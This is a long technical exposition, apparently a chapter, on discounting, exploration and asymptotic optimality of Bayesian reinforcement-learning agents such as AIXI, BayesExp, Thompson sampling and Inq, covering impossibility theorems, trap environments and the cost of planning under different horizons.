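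Lock-in is a classical result. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces it to Rothschild, who showed it in 1974 for two arms that pay 0 or 1. Banks and Sundaram extended it in 1992 to general reward distributions, for priors with finitely many possibilities. Hutter's 2006 paper cites Berry and Fristedt's 1985 book on bandits and Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 textbook on stochastic systems for the general statement that a Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck on a suboptimal arm for any γ below 1. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a wider class of control problems with discounting. They found that under general conditions the agent's beliefs always converge, though not necessarily to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases.

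Letting γ approach 1 does not solve the problem. For arms that pay 0 or 1, Kelly showed in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (1981) that the optimal policy then tends to a least-failures rule, which pulls the arm that has failed least often. This rule never abandons an arm for good, so the agent learns everything about all of them, but it never settles on the best one. If one arm pays with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the better arm fails on average once in ten pulls and the worse once in two. To keep their failures equal, the agent gives the worse arm one pull in six, so its average reward is 0.83 instead of 0.9. A growing horizon avoids both problems, because the agent has a finite horizon at every age and so still has a reason to use what it knows.

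### Environments in which mistakes can be undone

In a bandit, a bad pull affects only the reward for that step. In a Markov decision process, where the agent always observes the current state, a bad action can also leave the agent in a bad state. Hutter calls a process with finitely many states ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. In such a process, the agent can get from its present state to any other, however badly it has acted. Many authors use a much stronger condition, requiring every policy to visit all states. A bandit is a simple ergodic process, since every arm is available at every step.

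An agent with a short horizon gains little from being able to undo its mistakes. If a mistake takes 50 steps without reward to undo, those steps carry 92 per cent of the remaining weight when γ = 0.95. For an agent with a quadratic discount, they carry 4.8 per cent at age 1,000 and 0.005 per cent at age one million. Leike therefore defines recoverability in terms of both the environment and the discount. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy throughout, while another follows the worst policy until step k and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step k on tends to zero as k grows. Leike notes that when the horizon grows without limit, this holds in a wide class of finite-state environments in which the agent can always find its way back, even if it cannot observe the state directly. With a geometric discount,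 those environments are in general not recoverable.

A short horizon can also keep an agent from taking a harmless risk. Suppose one action pays 1/2 at every step, and the agent has never tried the other. It gives probability 0.01 to the other action paying 1 every time, and 0.99 to it leading into a detour of 101 steps without reward. With γ = 0.95, trying the other action is worth about 0.013, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The agent would need to be almost 50 per cent sure of the good outcome before it tried. A quadratic agent finds trying better than never trying from age 9,899 onward, and by the argument for the one-pull example it does try at some finite age. Leike observes that with a bounded horizon, a prior of this kind can lock a Bayesian agent into a poor policy in ergodic processes, so the condition on the horizon is essential to the theorem below.

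### If any policy can learn, the Bayesian agent can

A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in every one of them. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that if a class has such a policy, a Bayesian agent is also self-optimizing in it. More recent work, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), still cites this result.

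Let ξ be a mixture of a finite or countable class of environments, with a positive prior weight on each. The Bayes-mixture policy maximizes the discounted value under ξ. If there are reference policies π_1, π_2, …, one for each step, such that the value of π_k at step k approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, then with probability one the value of the Bayes-mixture policy does too. The reference policies don't have to fit together into one sensible plan, and π_k may even ignore everything that happened before step k.

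The proof rests on the value-difference lemma. Call the shortfall of a policy in an environment ν the optimal value in ν minus the policy's value there. Let w_k(ν) be the agent's belief in ν at step k, and let μ be the true environment. The lemma bounds the agent's shortfall:

shortfall of the Bayes-mixture policy in μ ≤ (1/w_k(μ)) · Σ_ν w_k(ν) · (shortfall of π_k in ν)

It takes three steps to prove:

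1. No shortfall is negative, so w_k(μ) times the agent's shortfall in μ is at most the average of its shortfalls over all environments, weighted by its beliefs.
2. The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, with the same weights. The Bayes-mixture policy maximizes this average, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of π_k.
3. Dividing by w_k(μ) gives the bound.

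For example, if π_k is within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the true one, the agent is within 0.01 of the optimum.

Convergence requires the sum on the right to tend to zero while w_k(μ) stays away from zero. Every term tends to zero by assumption. There may be infinitely many terms, but all shortfalls are at most 1, and environments with a tiny total prior weight are very unlikely ever to gain much of the agent's belief. All but a finite number of the terms therefore very probably add up to little.

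The belief w_k(μ) equals the prior weight of μ times μ/ξ, the ratio of the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to the percepts so far. Hutter considers the inverse ratio ξ/μ, which starts at 1 and, if μ is the true environment, cannot increase on average. Because this ratio is also non-negative, it converges to a finite number with probability one, so the belief in μ has a positive lower limit. The same properties imply that the probability of misleading evidence ever cutting the belief in the true environment to a hundredth of its prior weight is at most 1 in 100.

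The lemma doesn't require the agent to identify the true environment. Its belief in μ may stay small forever, as long as the other environments it considers plausible don't lead it to act badly. The agent also needs no separate exploration rule.

Readers have often misunderstood which history the theorem refers to. Leike points out that the reference policies must do well on the history that the Bayesian agent produces in the true environment. If they do well only on their own histories, which may contain much more exploration, the theorem implies nothing about the agent. Since the agent's actions are hard to predict, the safest way to apply the theorem is to find reference policies that do well after every possible history.

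### Why ergodic processes have such policies

The proof so far requires only that the discount be summable, whatever its horizon. The horizon affects whether suitable reference policies exist. Hutter showed that they exist for ergodic Markov decision processes if γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1, which makes the effective horizon tend to infinity.

From step k on, his policy π_k ignores the past and acts at random for n steps. It then estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action led from one state to another, and follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

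Because the environment is ergodic, some sequence of at most S-1 transitions leads from any state to any other, where S is the number of states. If there are A actions and the smallest non-zero transition probability is t, a random policy completes the sequence with probability at least (t/A)^(S-1). The expected number of times the agent tries each action in each state during the random phase therefore grows in proportion to n, and the error of its estimates shrinks like 1/√n. Processes with similar transition probabilities have similar optimal policies, so for large n the agent acts almost optimally after the random phase.

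The n steps of the random phase carry a share 1 - Γ_(k+n)/Γ_k of the remaining weight. With a growing horizon, this share tends to zero as k grows for every fixed n, so we can let n grow slowly with k as well. With the quadratic discount and n = √k, the random phase at age one million lasts 1,000 steps and carries 0.1 per cent of the weight. As k grows, the estimates become exact and the share of the weight used to get them tends to zero. With γ = 0.95, the same 1,000 steps carry practically all of the weight, and a phase short enough to carry little weight is too short to learn much from.

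The argument also depends on recoverability after the random phase, a step Hutter's sketch omits, because that phase may leave the agent in a worse state than optimal behaviour would have. Since the process is ergodic, the agent can reach a good state within a number of steps that doesn't depend on its age, and the growing horizon makes this delay negligible too. If the environment contained a trap, random actions would eventually lead into it, and the agent would lose nearly all its remaining value however long its horizon.

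Together, the two theorems imply that the Bayes-mixture policy is self-optimizing in any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes if γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1. The class may include every such process with rational transition probabilities, and these can approximate any other arbitrarily closely. Hutter described this as the first purely Bayesian policy of its kind with consistent plans, and believed the result was new even for bandits.

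For weights that never increase, the proof needs only that the horizon tends to infinity for every ε, which is weaker than his condition. He also mentions some partially observable processes, repeated games and prediction problems as classes with self-optimizing policies, but does not prove this in that paper.

### Average reward and speed of learning

In an ergodic process, an agent that is self-optimizing under a discount also earns the highest average reward if the discount weights never increase and the horizon grows without limit but at most in proportion to age. Self-optimization alone doesn't guarantee this. Under these conditions, the best possible long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, and the optimal discounted value converges to it. The expected discounted value of the Bayes-mixture policy therefore converges to it too, and by Hutter's theorem on discounted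 and average value, so does the policy's expected average reward. The quadratic discount meets these conditions, but the near-edge discount 1/(k ln²k) does not.

Leike proves a similar result for recoverable environments in general. If an agent's expected gap to the optimal value tends to zero, then its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time. The result requires positive, decreasing discount weights and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age, as under the sub-geometric discount. He warns that with a horizon proportional to age, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploration.

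These results don't show how soon the agent learns. In a process with ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state within nine random steps is about 2 × 10^(-12). Hutter gives a rate for an undiscounted agent with a known lifetime m. The agent explores at random for about m^(2/3) steps and then exploits, so exploration and estimation errors each cause a loss of about m^(-1/3) per step, up to a constant that depends on the process. With a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for about 10,000 steps and the loss is of the order of 1 per cent. For a finite class of processes, the Bayes-mixture policy with lifetime m learns at least this fast.

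Other algorithms do far better. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives one whose total regret over T steps grows only as a constant times log T, with the smallest constant that any reasonable algorithm can achieve. It covers processes in which every state is reachable from every other and doesn't discount at all, so a growing horizon is not the only way to learn in such environments. The algorithm is hard to implement because the constant is difficult to compute. Hutter's theorem instead concerns when an agent that only maximizes its expected discounted reward will explore enough without an explicit instruction to explore.

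The theorem requires a mixture that contains only ergodic processes, so the agent must already know that its environment is one. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't cover it even when the true environment is a simple bandit. Leike shows that an unfortunate choice of universal machine can make AIXI stay with any arm whose expected reward is above zero, because its prior then gives most of the weight to environments where trying another arm ends all future reward. An agent with a long enough horizon will risk a detour of 101 steps, but lengthening the horizon doesn't make it more willing to risk a permanent loss.

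## Asymptotic optimality across all computable environments

### Three notions of optimality in the limit

Some computable environments contain traps, and some give a high reward only after a long, exact sequence of actions. No agent can avoid mistakes in every computable environment, so theorists ask whether an agent's performance at least approaches the optimum in the long run.

Call the optimal value at step k minus the agent's own value the gap. Both values refer to the true environment and the history that the agent has produced there. An agent is optimal in a class of environments in one of these senses if the condition holds in every member of the class:

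- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** the gap tends to zero.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** the average of the gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean:** the expected gap tends to zero.

If the agent or the environment involves chance, the strong and weak conditions must hold with probability one. Lattimore and Hutter define self-optimizing policies more strictly, requiring them to do well after every history, not only the histories they produce.

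Strong optimality implies the other two. If the gap tends to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, so does its expectation. Neither of the weaker notions implies the other. Suppose an agent acts optimally except that it plays badly for 90 steps after every power of ten. The running average of its gap tends to zero, but the gap itself is large infinitely often, and so is its expectation, because these lapses are certain. Conversely, suppose that for each n, an agent has a gap of 1 from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) with probability 1/n, independently of its other lapses. The expected gap is about 1/n, which tends to zero. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability one there are infinitely many lapses, and at the end of each the average gap is at least 1/2.

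Weak asymptotic optimality allows serious mistakes if the share of time the agent spends on them shrinks to zero, and asymptotic optimality in mean allows them if their probability shrinks to zero. When the agent and environment are both deterministic, the expected gap equals the actual gap, so optimality in mean is equivalent to strong optimality.

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refuted this and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to every static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the refutation is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

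A short argument for deterministic environments shows how this happens. Suppose the agent has two actions, up and down. Up gives a reward of 1/2. Playing down at age k starts a detour of H_k(1/k) steps, during which the agent gets no reward and its actions have no effect. After the detour, at most a fraction 1/k of the discount weight is left. A detour that starts at age 100 lasts 9,900 steps under the quadratic discount and 90 steps under the geometric discount with γ = 0.95.

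Suppose the agent started infinitely many detours. Each time, its true value would be at most 1/k. The probability that its mixture assigns to the percepts so far falls as the history grows, but never below w, the prior weight of the true environment. This probability therefore converges to a positive limit, so the probability the mixture assigns to the agent's entire actual future, given its past, tends to 1. The agent's estimate of its own value at the start of a detour would thus tend to zero. But its posterior probability for the true environment is always at least w, and always playing up has value 1/2 there, so the agent must value that alternative at w/2 or more. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't choose a plan it values less than an available alternative, so it starts only finitely many detours.

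Let T be a step after the agent last plays down. A second environment is the same except that playing down at step T or later pays 1 at that step and at every step afterwards. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it never plays down again in either. From step T on, it receives 1/2 at every step when it could receive 1, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

A growing horizon doesn't help here. It eventually leads an agent to risk a detour of 101 steps, but the class of all computable environments also contains detours that lengthen along with the horizon. A program must be able to compute the length of these detours, so this argument needs the horizon to have a computable bound. Orseau's second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), has such a restriction in its title. That excludes the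 universal discount, whose half-horizon outgrows every computable function. The paper's abstract also states that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational one, even where it is suboptimal. Under the agent's beliefs, another detour lowers its expected reward.

### Strong optimality is out of reach for deterministic agents

Orseau's result leaves open whether a different kind of agent could do better. Lattimore and Hutter considered every policy that maps histories to actions, computable or not, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The first part of their Theorem 8 shows that, for every computable discount, no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

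The proof again compares two environments. In the plain one, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, so the optimal value is 1/2. A run of downs that carries more than a quarter of the remaining weight reduces the agent's value to 3/8 or less at the start of the run. With γ = 0.95, six downs in a row are enough. The value of a strongly optimal agent tends to 1/2, so from some step T on it never starts such a run. In the second environment, a run of this length that starts at step T or later unlocks a reward of 1 for its last step and for every down after that. The agent never makes such a run, so its value is at most 1/2. From step T on, always playing down would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap never falls below 1/4.

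The discount must be computable so that the second environment can calculate the required run length at each age. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discounts, but expect these discounts to be rather pathological.

The second part of the theorem shows that no computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount. An environment can simulate a computable agent and give reward 1 only for the action the agent doesn't choose, so the agent gets 1 less than the optimal reward at every step. If the agent randomizes, the environment can reward the less likely of two actions, which limits the agent's expected reward to about half of the possible reward.

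### The quadratic discount excludes weak optimality too

Weakly optimal agents may keep exploring, as long as exploration takes a vanishing share of their time. The third part of Theorem 8 shows that, under the quadratic discount, this is too little exploration for any deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, to be weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Consider an environment where the action up gives reward 1/2 and the action down gives reward 1/4. The optimal policy always plays up and has value 1/2.

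**It tests down from step t to step 2t for infinitely many t.** Consider such a test, and an age s between t and 3t/2. The steps from s to 2t carry a share 1 - s/(2t+1) of the remaining weight, which is more than 1/4. On each of these steps the agent loses 1/4, so its value at age s is below 1/2 - 1/16. The ages from t to 3t/2 make up a quarter of the first 2t steps, and at the other ages the value is at most 1/2. The average value over the first 2t steps is therefore below

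1/2 - (1/4) · (1/16) = 1/2 - 1/64

Because this happens again at every test, the average gap keeps returning to more than 1/64 and doesn't tend to zero.

**It makes only finitely many such tests.** Choose T later than the start of the last one. In a second environment, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 1/4, until the agent has played down at every step from some t ≥ T to 2t. From then on, down pays 1. The agent's rewards are the same as in the plain environment, so it never makes the required test, and its value is at most 1/2. An agent of age t ≥ T that played only down would receive 1/4 up to step 2t and 1 afterwards. The later steps carry a share t/(2t+1) of the weight, so its value would be

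1/4 + (3/4) · t/(2t+1)

which tends to 5/8. The gap is therefore at least about 1/8 at every late age, and so is its long-run average.

Either way, the agent isn't weakly optimal. The second environment is computable because a program for it needs only the number T, which is fixed for any given agent.

The condition in the printed definition of the second environment should evidently read "up" where it reads "down". As printed, before the agent unlocks the reward of 1, down gives a reward of 1/2 and up gives 1/2 - ε, where ε is the difference set to 1/4 in the example above. An agent could then tell the two environments apart as soon as it played up after step T, and the proof would fail. The paper's next calculation correctly uses 1/2 - ε for down, and the corresponding definition in the first part of the theorem has 1/2 for up. That calculation does start the reward of 1 one step too early,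 at step 2t instead of 2t+1. Correcting this changes the value at age 1,000 from 0.625 to 0.6248 and makes no difference in the limit.

The result depends on the horizon because the number of steps to the hidden reward equals the agent's age. Under the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step after the test would carry less than 10^(-22) of the remaining weight for an agent of age 1,000, so missing it would barely reduce the agent's value. Under the quadratic discount, the same reward carries half of the remaining weight at every age. The agent therefore can't ignore it, and looking for it takes a number of steps proportional to the agent's age.

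### Short bursts suffice under geometric discounting

For the geometric discount, Lattimore and Hutter (Theorem 11) construct a policy that is weakly optimal, with probability one, in all deterministic computable environments. The policy uses as its model the first environment in a fixed list of these environments that is consistent with its history. It usually takes the action that would be optimal in this model. At each step k, it also starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of about ln k exploration steps, in which it chooses actions by tossing a fair coin.

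These bursts take very little time. In the first million steps the agent starts about 14 of them, and they last about

Σ (ln k)/k ≈ (ln 10^6)²/2 ≈ 95

steps in total. In the first billion steps they take about 215. Since the total grows only with the square of the logarithm of age, the share of time spent exploring tends to zero.

The proof has three steps.

1. The model eventually stops changing. The agent moves down the list only when an environment contradicts its history, and it can never move past the true one. From some step on, it keeps the same model, which may be wrong.
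2. The policy that is optimal in this model is also nearly optimal on average in the true environment. If it weren't, there would be so many steps with a substantial gap that, with probability one, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps. By the approximation lemma, a substantial gap means that following the truly optimal policy for one effective horizon, say h steps, would contradict the model. A long enough burst of coin tosses reproduces those h actions with probability 2^(-h). This probability is the same at every age because the horizon is constant, so one of the infinitely many bursts succeeds. The agent would then have dropped the model.
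3. Bursts are rare, so for most of its life the agent follows the model's policy for at least one whole horizon ahead. Its own average value therefore approaches that of the model's policy.

This can take extremely long. With γ = 0.95 and a gap of 0.1, the horizon is 45 steps, and bursts reach this length at about age 3.5 × 10^19. If only one sequence of 45 actions contradicts the model, the agent needs about 2^45, or 35 trillion, bursts on average to find it. By age k it has started only about ln k bursts, so its age at 35 trillion bursts would have about 15 trillion digits.

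Lattimore and Hutter proved the negative result for one discount and the positive result for geometric ones. They expected, but did not prove, that Theorem 11 would extend "without great difficulty" to discounts whose horizon grows at most logarithmically with age, with longer bursts and a different probability of starting them. They also believed, without proving it, that the third part of Theorem 8 extends to every computable discount whose horizon is at least proportional to age at infinitely many ages, though with a messy proof. The logarithmic case may be harder than they suggest, at least if the agent explores by tossing coins. If the horizon is 2 ln k steps at age k, it is about 28 steps at age one million, and with two possible actions there are 268 million sequences of that length. The number of sequences grows faster than the agent's age, so the chance of ever finding the right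 one late in life becomes small.

### Agents that explore with a purpose

Later agents explore more selectively, and each comes with its own condition on the horizon.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) restricts the class of environments instead of weakening the notion of optimality. It considers a finite class of deterministic environments and a geometric discount. Among the environments consistent with its history, the agent picks the one with the highest optimal value. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until something contradicts it, then picks again. Because the class is finite, contradictions eventually stop. After that, the agent receives exactly the rewards it would receive in its chosen environment, and no other consistent environment, including the true one, had a higher optimal value when the agent made its choice. The agent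 is therefore optimal at every step from some point on.

Each contradiction can affect only about one effective horizon of steps before it. Sunehag and Hutter use this to show that in a class of N environments, the normalized gap exceeds ε on at most N · ln(1/ε)/(1-γ) steps. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this is about 92 steps per environment. For a finite class of stochastic environments, the agent discards any candidate that assigns its history less than z times the probability the best candidate assigns. With probability at least 1 - z(N-1), its gap then eventually stays below any given ε. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to compact classes, meaning infinite classes that finitely many members can approximate to any accuracy.

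The proof for deterministic environments needs only one property of the geometric discount, which is that its plans stay consistent over time. The quadratic discount has the same property, so eventual optimality holds there too. The bound doesn't carry over, because a contradiction at step t can make every step from about εt to t suboptimal, which for small ε is nearly all the steps so far.

Optimism fails in the infinite class that contains the plain environment from the third part of Theorem 8 and, for every T, the environment with a hidden reward for that T. In the plain environment, an optimistic agent would play down forever and receive 1/4 at every step instead of 1/2. Whenever it had ruled out the hidden reward for one T, the class would still contain an environment with a slightly larger T in which a reward of 1 was available within the next step or two.

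Lattimore and Hutter believed that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in bursts, as their earlier agent did. In 2014 they published BayesExp, which behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent except when it can expect to learn a lot. It measures learning by information gain, which is how far new percepts move the agent's beliefs. Whenever some policy has an expected information gain above a threshold ε_k, the agent follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon of H_k(ε_k) steps.

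According to Leike, this is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if the horizon does not shrink with age and H_k(ε_k)/ε_k grows more slowly than age. Whenever the horizon grows more slowly than age for every fixed ε, there is a threshold ε_k that falls slowly to zero and meets the second condition.

The condition limits the time the agent spends exploring. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's expected lifetime information gain is finite. Each exploration phase accounts for at least about ε_k of that gain, so there are at most on the order of 1/ε_k phases, which take at most on the order of H_k(ε_k)/ε_k steps. For example, if the total gain is 10 units and the threshold ε_k is 0.1, there are at most 100 phases. Under the sub-geometric discount e^(-√k)/√k, a phase at age 100 million lasts about 46,000 steps, so 100 phases take at most 4.6 per cent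 of the agent's life. At age ten billion, they take at most 0.46 per cent. Under the quadratic discount, a single phase would last nine times as long as the agent has lived.

A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the policy that is optimal there for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved in 2016 that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero in all computable environments. The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows.

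This holds because the agent's random draws make it test the relevant policies. Let μ be the true environment and ν another that the agent still has a fair chance of drawing. The agent regularly follows the optimal policies of both, so its beliefs about their results become accurate, and environments with different predictions lose posterior weight. Each of the two policies therefore comes to earn nearly the same in μ as in ν. Since ν's optimal policy earns at least as much in ν as μ's does, the same is nearly true in μ. Every policy that the agent is likely to follow is then nearly optimal.

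Leike's theorem doesn't give strong optimality for Thompson sampling, because the agent can still occasionally draw a bad environment and act on it for a whole horizon. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the theorem concerns convergence in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality.

Cohen and colleagues' main result is that their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability one in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, such as that of geometric discounting.

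Inq explores through "expeditions". An m-step expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, for every length m, Inq may take the next action of an m-step expedition that it could have begun now or at any of the last m-1 steps. The probability of each option is proportional to its expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). There are up to m options for each m, so their total probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these bounds sum to 1 over all m, as the weights of the quadratic discount do. When Inq doesn't explore, it maximizes its expected reward like a Bayes-optimal agent.

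Committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lower an agent's value, so Inq decides at every step whether to continue. To finish a six-step expedition, it must make the same choice six times, each time with probability at most 1/252. The probability of finishing is therefore below 10^(-14), which is still enough to prove a limit theorem.

The proof uses the finite entropy of the prior, as BayesExp does. Since the total information is finite, the expected information gain from expeditions of each length tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once even the most informative expedition of m steps would yield almost no information, the agent's predictions for the next m steps are accurate under every policy. If the horizon is bounded, a fixed number of steps accounts for all but ε of the value at every age, so the agent chooses a nearly optimal policy and rarely deviates from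 it.

With a growing horizon, the agent would need accurate predictions over a stretch of time that lengthens as it ages. The proof guarantees accuracy over any fixed stretch, but not over a growing one. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, and leave the question open.

They also simulated a simplified Inq in grid worlds with a single reward dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which tended to act randomly when its sampled environment placed the dispenser beyond its planning range. These tests give little evidence about the role of the horizon, because the agents planned only six steps ahead with γ = 0.99, and those steps carry less than 6 per cent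 of the discount weight.

### How randomized agents escape the impossibility proofs

Inq achieves strong optimality under geometric discounting. Theorem 8 rules this out only for deterministic policies, and Inq makes random choices as it acts. The value of a randomized agent averages over random choices it hasn't yet made, so an unlikely test lowers that value only slightly in advance, even if the test later happens.

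In the first pair of environments, γ = 0.95 and a reward is hidden behind six downs in a row. Suppose that at each step k from 3 onward, the agent plays down with probability 1/ln k, independently of its other choices. This probability tends to zero, and so does the gap in the plain environment. At age one million, a run of six starts at a given step with probability (1/13.8)^6, or about one in seven million. The sum of these probabilities over all ages is infinite, so with probability one the agent makes such runs infinitely often. It therefore finds the hidden reward, whatever T is. The same holds for runs of any fixed length. If the agent made all its coin tosses before it started, it would be a deterministic agent with a fixed list of tests, and Theorem 8 would apply.

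Independent tosses cannot keep producing runs as long as the agent's age. At age 1,000, a run of 1,000 downs has a probability below 10^(-839). Once the probability of playing down is below 1/2, a run of k downs at age k has probability at most 2^(-k). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many such runs occur. An agent that explores this way under the quadratic discount will probably miss a reward hidden late enough.

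The agent can do better by linking its choices. Suppose that at step 2^n it decides with probability 1/n to play down until step 2^(n+1). It makes infinitely many such tests, and its expected gap in the plain environment still tends to zero. But whenever it tests, its average gap rises above 1/64 again, as in the proof of Theorem 8. This agent is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Thompson sampling is also optimal in mean, for every horizon.

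A more cautious version avoids even that. The agent divides the test from 2^n to 2^(n+1) into about log₂ n equal legs, tosses a coin before each leg, and abandons the test if the coin lands tails. It completes the test with probability about 1/n, so it still completes infinitely many tests. At any moment it expects to play only about two more legs, and each leg carries a smaller share of the remaining weight as the number of legs grows, so its gap in the plain environment tends to zero along every history. In each environment with a hidden reward, it finds the reward with probability one and then keeps it. This agent is strongly optimal in all the environments that appear in the proof, though it is extremely slow, since the tests reach ten legs only at age 2^1024.

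The proof of the third part of Theorem 8 doesn't carry over to agents that randomize their actions. That doesn't show that a strongly or weakly optimal agent exists for the whole class of computable environments under the quadratic discount, because other environments are much harder to explore than a choice between up and down.

### Which notion is attainable under which horizon

The table covers computable discounts and the class of all computable environments. By the second part of Theorem 8, all the agents in it must be incomputable. However, Leike gives a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate its choices and eventually settle on the right ones, though there is no general way to tell when it has.

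| Notion | Bounded horizon, e.g. geometric | Horizon grows more slowly than age, e.g. sub-geometric | Horizon proportional to age: quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, deterministic agent | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Strong, randomized agent | yes (Inq) | open, suspected impossible | open, suspected impossible |
| Weak | yes (BayesExp; Lattimore and Hutter's agent in deterministic environments) | yes (BayesExp) | impossible for deterministic agents; the proof doesn't cover randomized ones |
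| In mean, deterministic agent | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| In mean, randomized agent | yes (Thompson sampling) | yes (Thompson sampling) | yes (Thompson sampling) |

Lattimore and Hutter expect the result on weak optimality for the quadratic discount to also hold for discounts whose horizons grow faster than the agent's age, such as 1/(k ln²k).

A more recent agent, AIQI (2026), predicts the discounted reward of its actions without modeling the environment. Its gap eventually stays below a chosen ε, provided that its initial hypotheses include the truth. Allowing a permanent gap makes the problem easier because the agent can keep exploring with a small constant probability. AIQI's guarantee covers only discounts with a bounded horizon, so it adds to the first column of the table but does not fill any open cells.

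### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

All three notions compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent which enters a "hell" it can never leave is therefore optimal from then on, since every policy does equally badly there. They regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that kills itself at the first step and receives zero reward ever after is asymptotically optimal but useless. They reply that we can still require an agent to make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in.

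The objection extends beyond a few odd cases, because these notions of optimality favour agents that walk into traps. Suppose that up gives a reward of 1/2 until a long run of downs opens a door. In one environment, the agent receives 1 at every step after the door opens. In another, it receives 0 at every step after that, whatever it does. The two environments are identical until the door opens, so an agent that is sure to find the reward in the first is also sure to fall into the trap in the second. Strong asymptotic optimality in both requires opening the door. If the run carries no more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, an agent that never opens the door stays at least about 1/4 below the optimal value forever in the first environment. An agent that opens it is optimal from then on in both, because no policy can earn more than 0 once it is in the trap.

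If nine out of ten such doors hide the trap, the agent that opens them all averages a reward of 0.1 per step in the long run, while the agent that leaves them shut averages 0.5. Only the agent that opens them all is asymptotically optimal.

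## What far-sightedness costs in planning, computation and data

The theorems on asymptotic optimality assume an agent with unlimited computing power and an endless life. A real agent has to plan with limited computing power and learn from limited experience. A longer horizon makes both harder, and if the horizon grows, both keep getting harder as the agent ages.

### Searching a tree of futures

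If the agent has two actions and the environment can return two percepts, each step has four possible outcomes and h steps have 4^h. If the environment has no structure the agent can exploit, an exact planner has to work back through all these branches. By the approximation lemma, the planner can stop at its ε-effective horizon and lose at most ε.

Under the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the half-horizon is 14 steps at every age, so the search tree has 4^14, or about 270 million, branches. A machine that checks a billion branches per second can search it in about a quarter of a second. An agent with the quadratic discount has the same half-horizon at age 14. At age 28 its half-horizon is 28 steps, the tree has about 7 × 10^16 branches, and the same machine needs more than two years. Each further step of life quadruples the work, so a machine a thousand times as fast could search the tree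 in the same time only until the agent is five steps older.

A constant horizon keeps planning feasible only if it is short. For ε = 0.05, the geometric agent has to look 59 steps ahead, which gives about 3 × 10^35 branches and takes about 10^19 years to compute, though this doesn't increase with age. A slowly growing horizon is a compromise. If the half-horizon is 2 ln k steps at age k, the tree has about k^2.8 branches, and the half-horizon reaches 28 steps only at age one million.

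In a Markov decision process with few states, far-sightedness takes much less computation. The agent only needs the best value of each state at each future step, and it can compute these values backwards from the horizon. With S states and A actions, each step takes about S²A multiplications, or 200 for ten states and two actions. To cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight at age 1,000, the quadratic agent must plan over 99,000 steps, which takes about 20 million multiplications. The geometric agent needs 90 steps and 18,000 multiplications. It can also use the same plan for life, because the relative weights of future steps never change, whereas the quadratic agent's best action in a given state may change with age.

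AIXI cannot take this shortcut, since its predictions depend on the whole history. Even in a Markov process, planning becomes hard if the agent sees only part of the state. *On the Computability of AIXI* cites proofs that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

### The experiment in AIXIjs

An agent that can't search the whole tree can sample it. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its samples on the actions that look best so far. At each branching point, it picks the action with the highest score

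V/(m·R) + C · √(ln T / T_a)

Here V is the action's average value in the simulations so far, m is the search depth and R is the range of possible rewards. T is the number of visits to this branching point, and T_a is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, scaled by the constant C.

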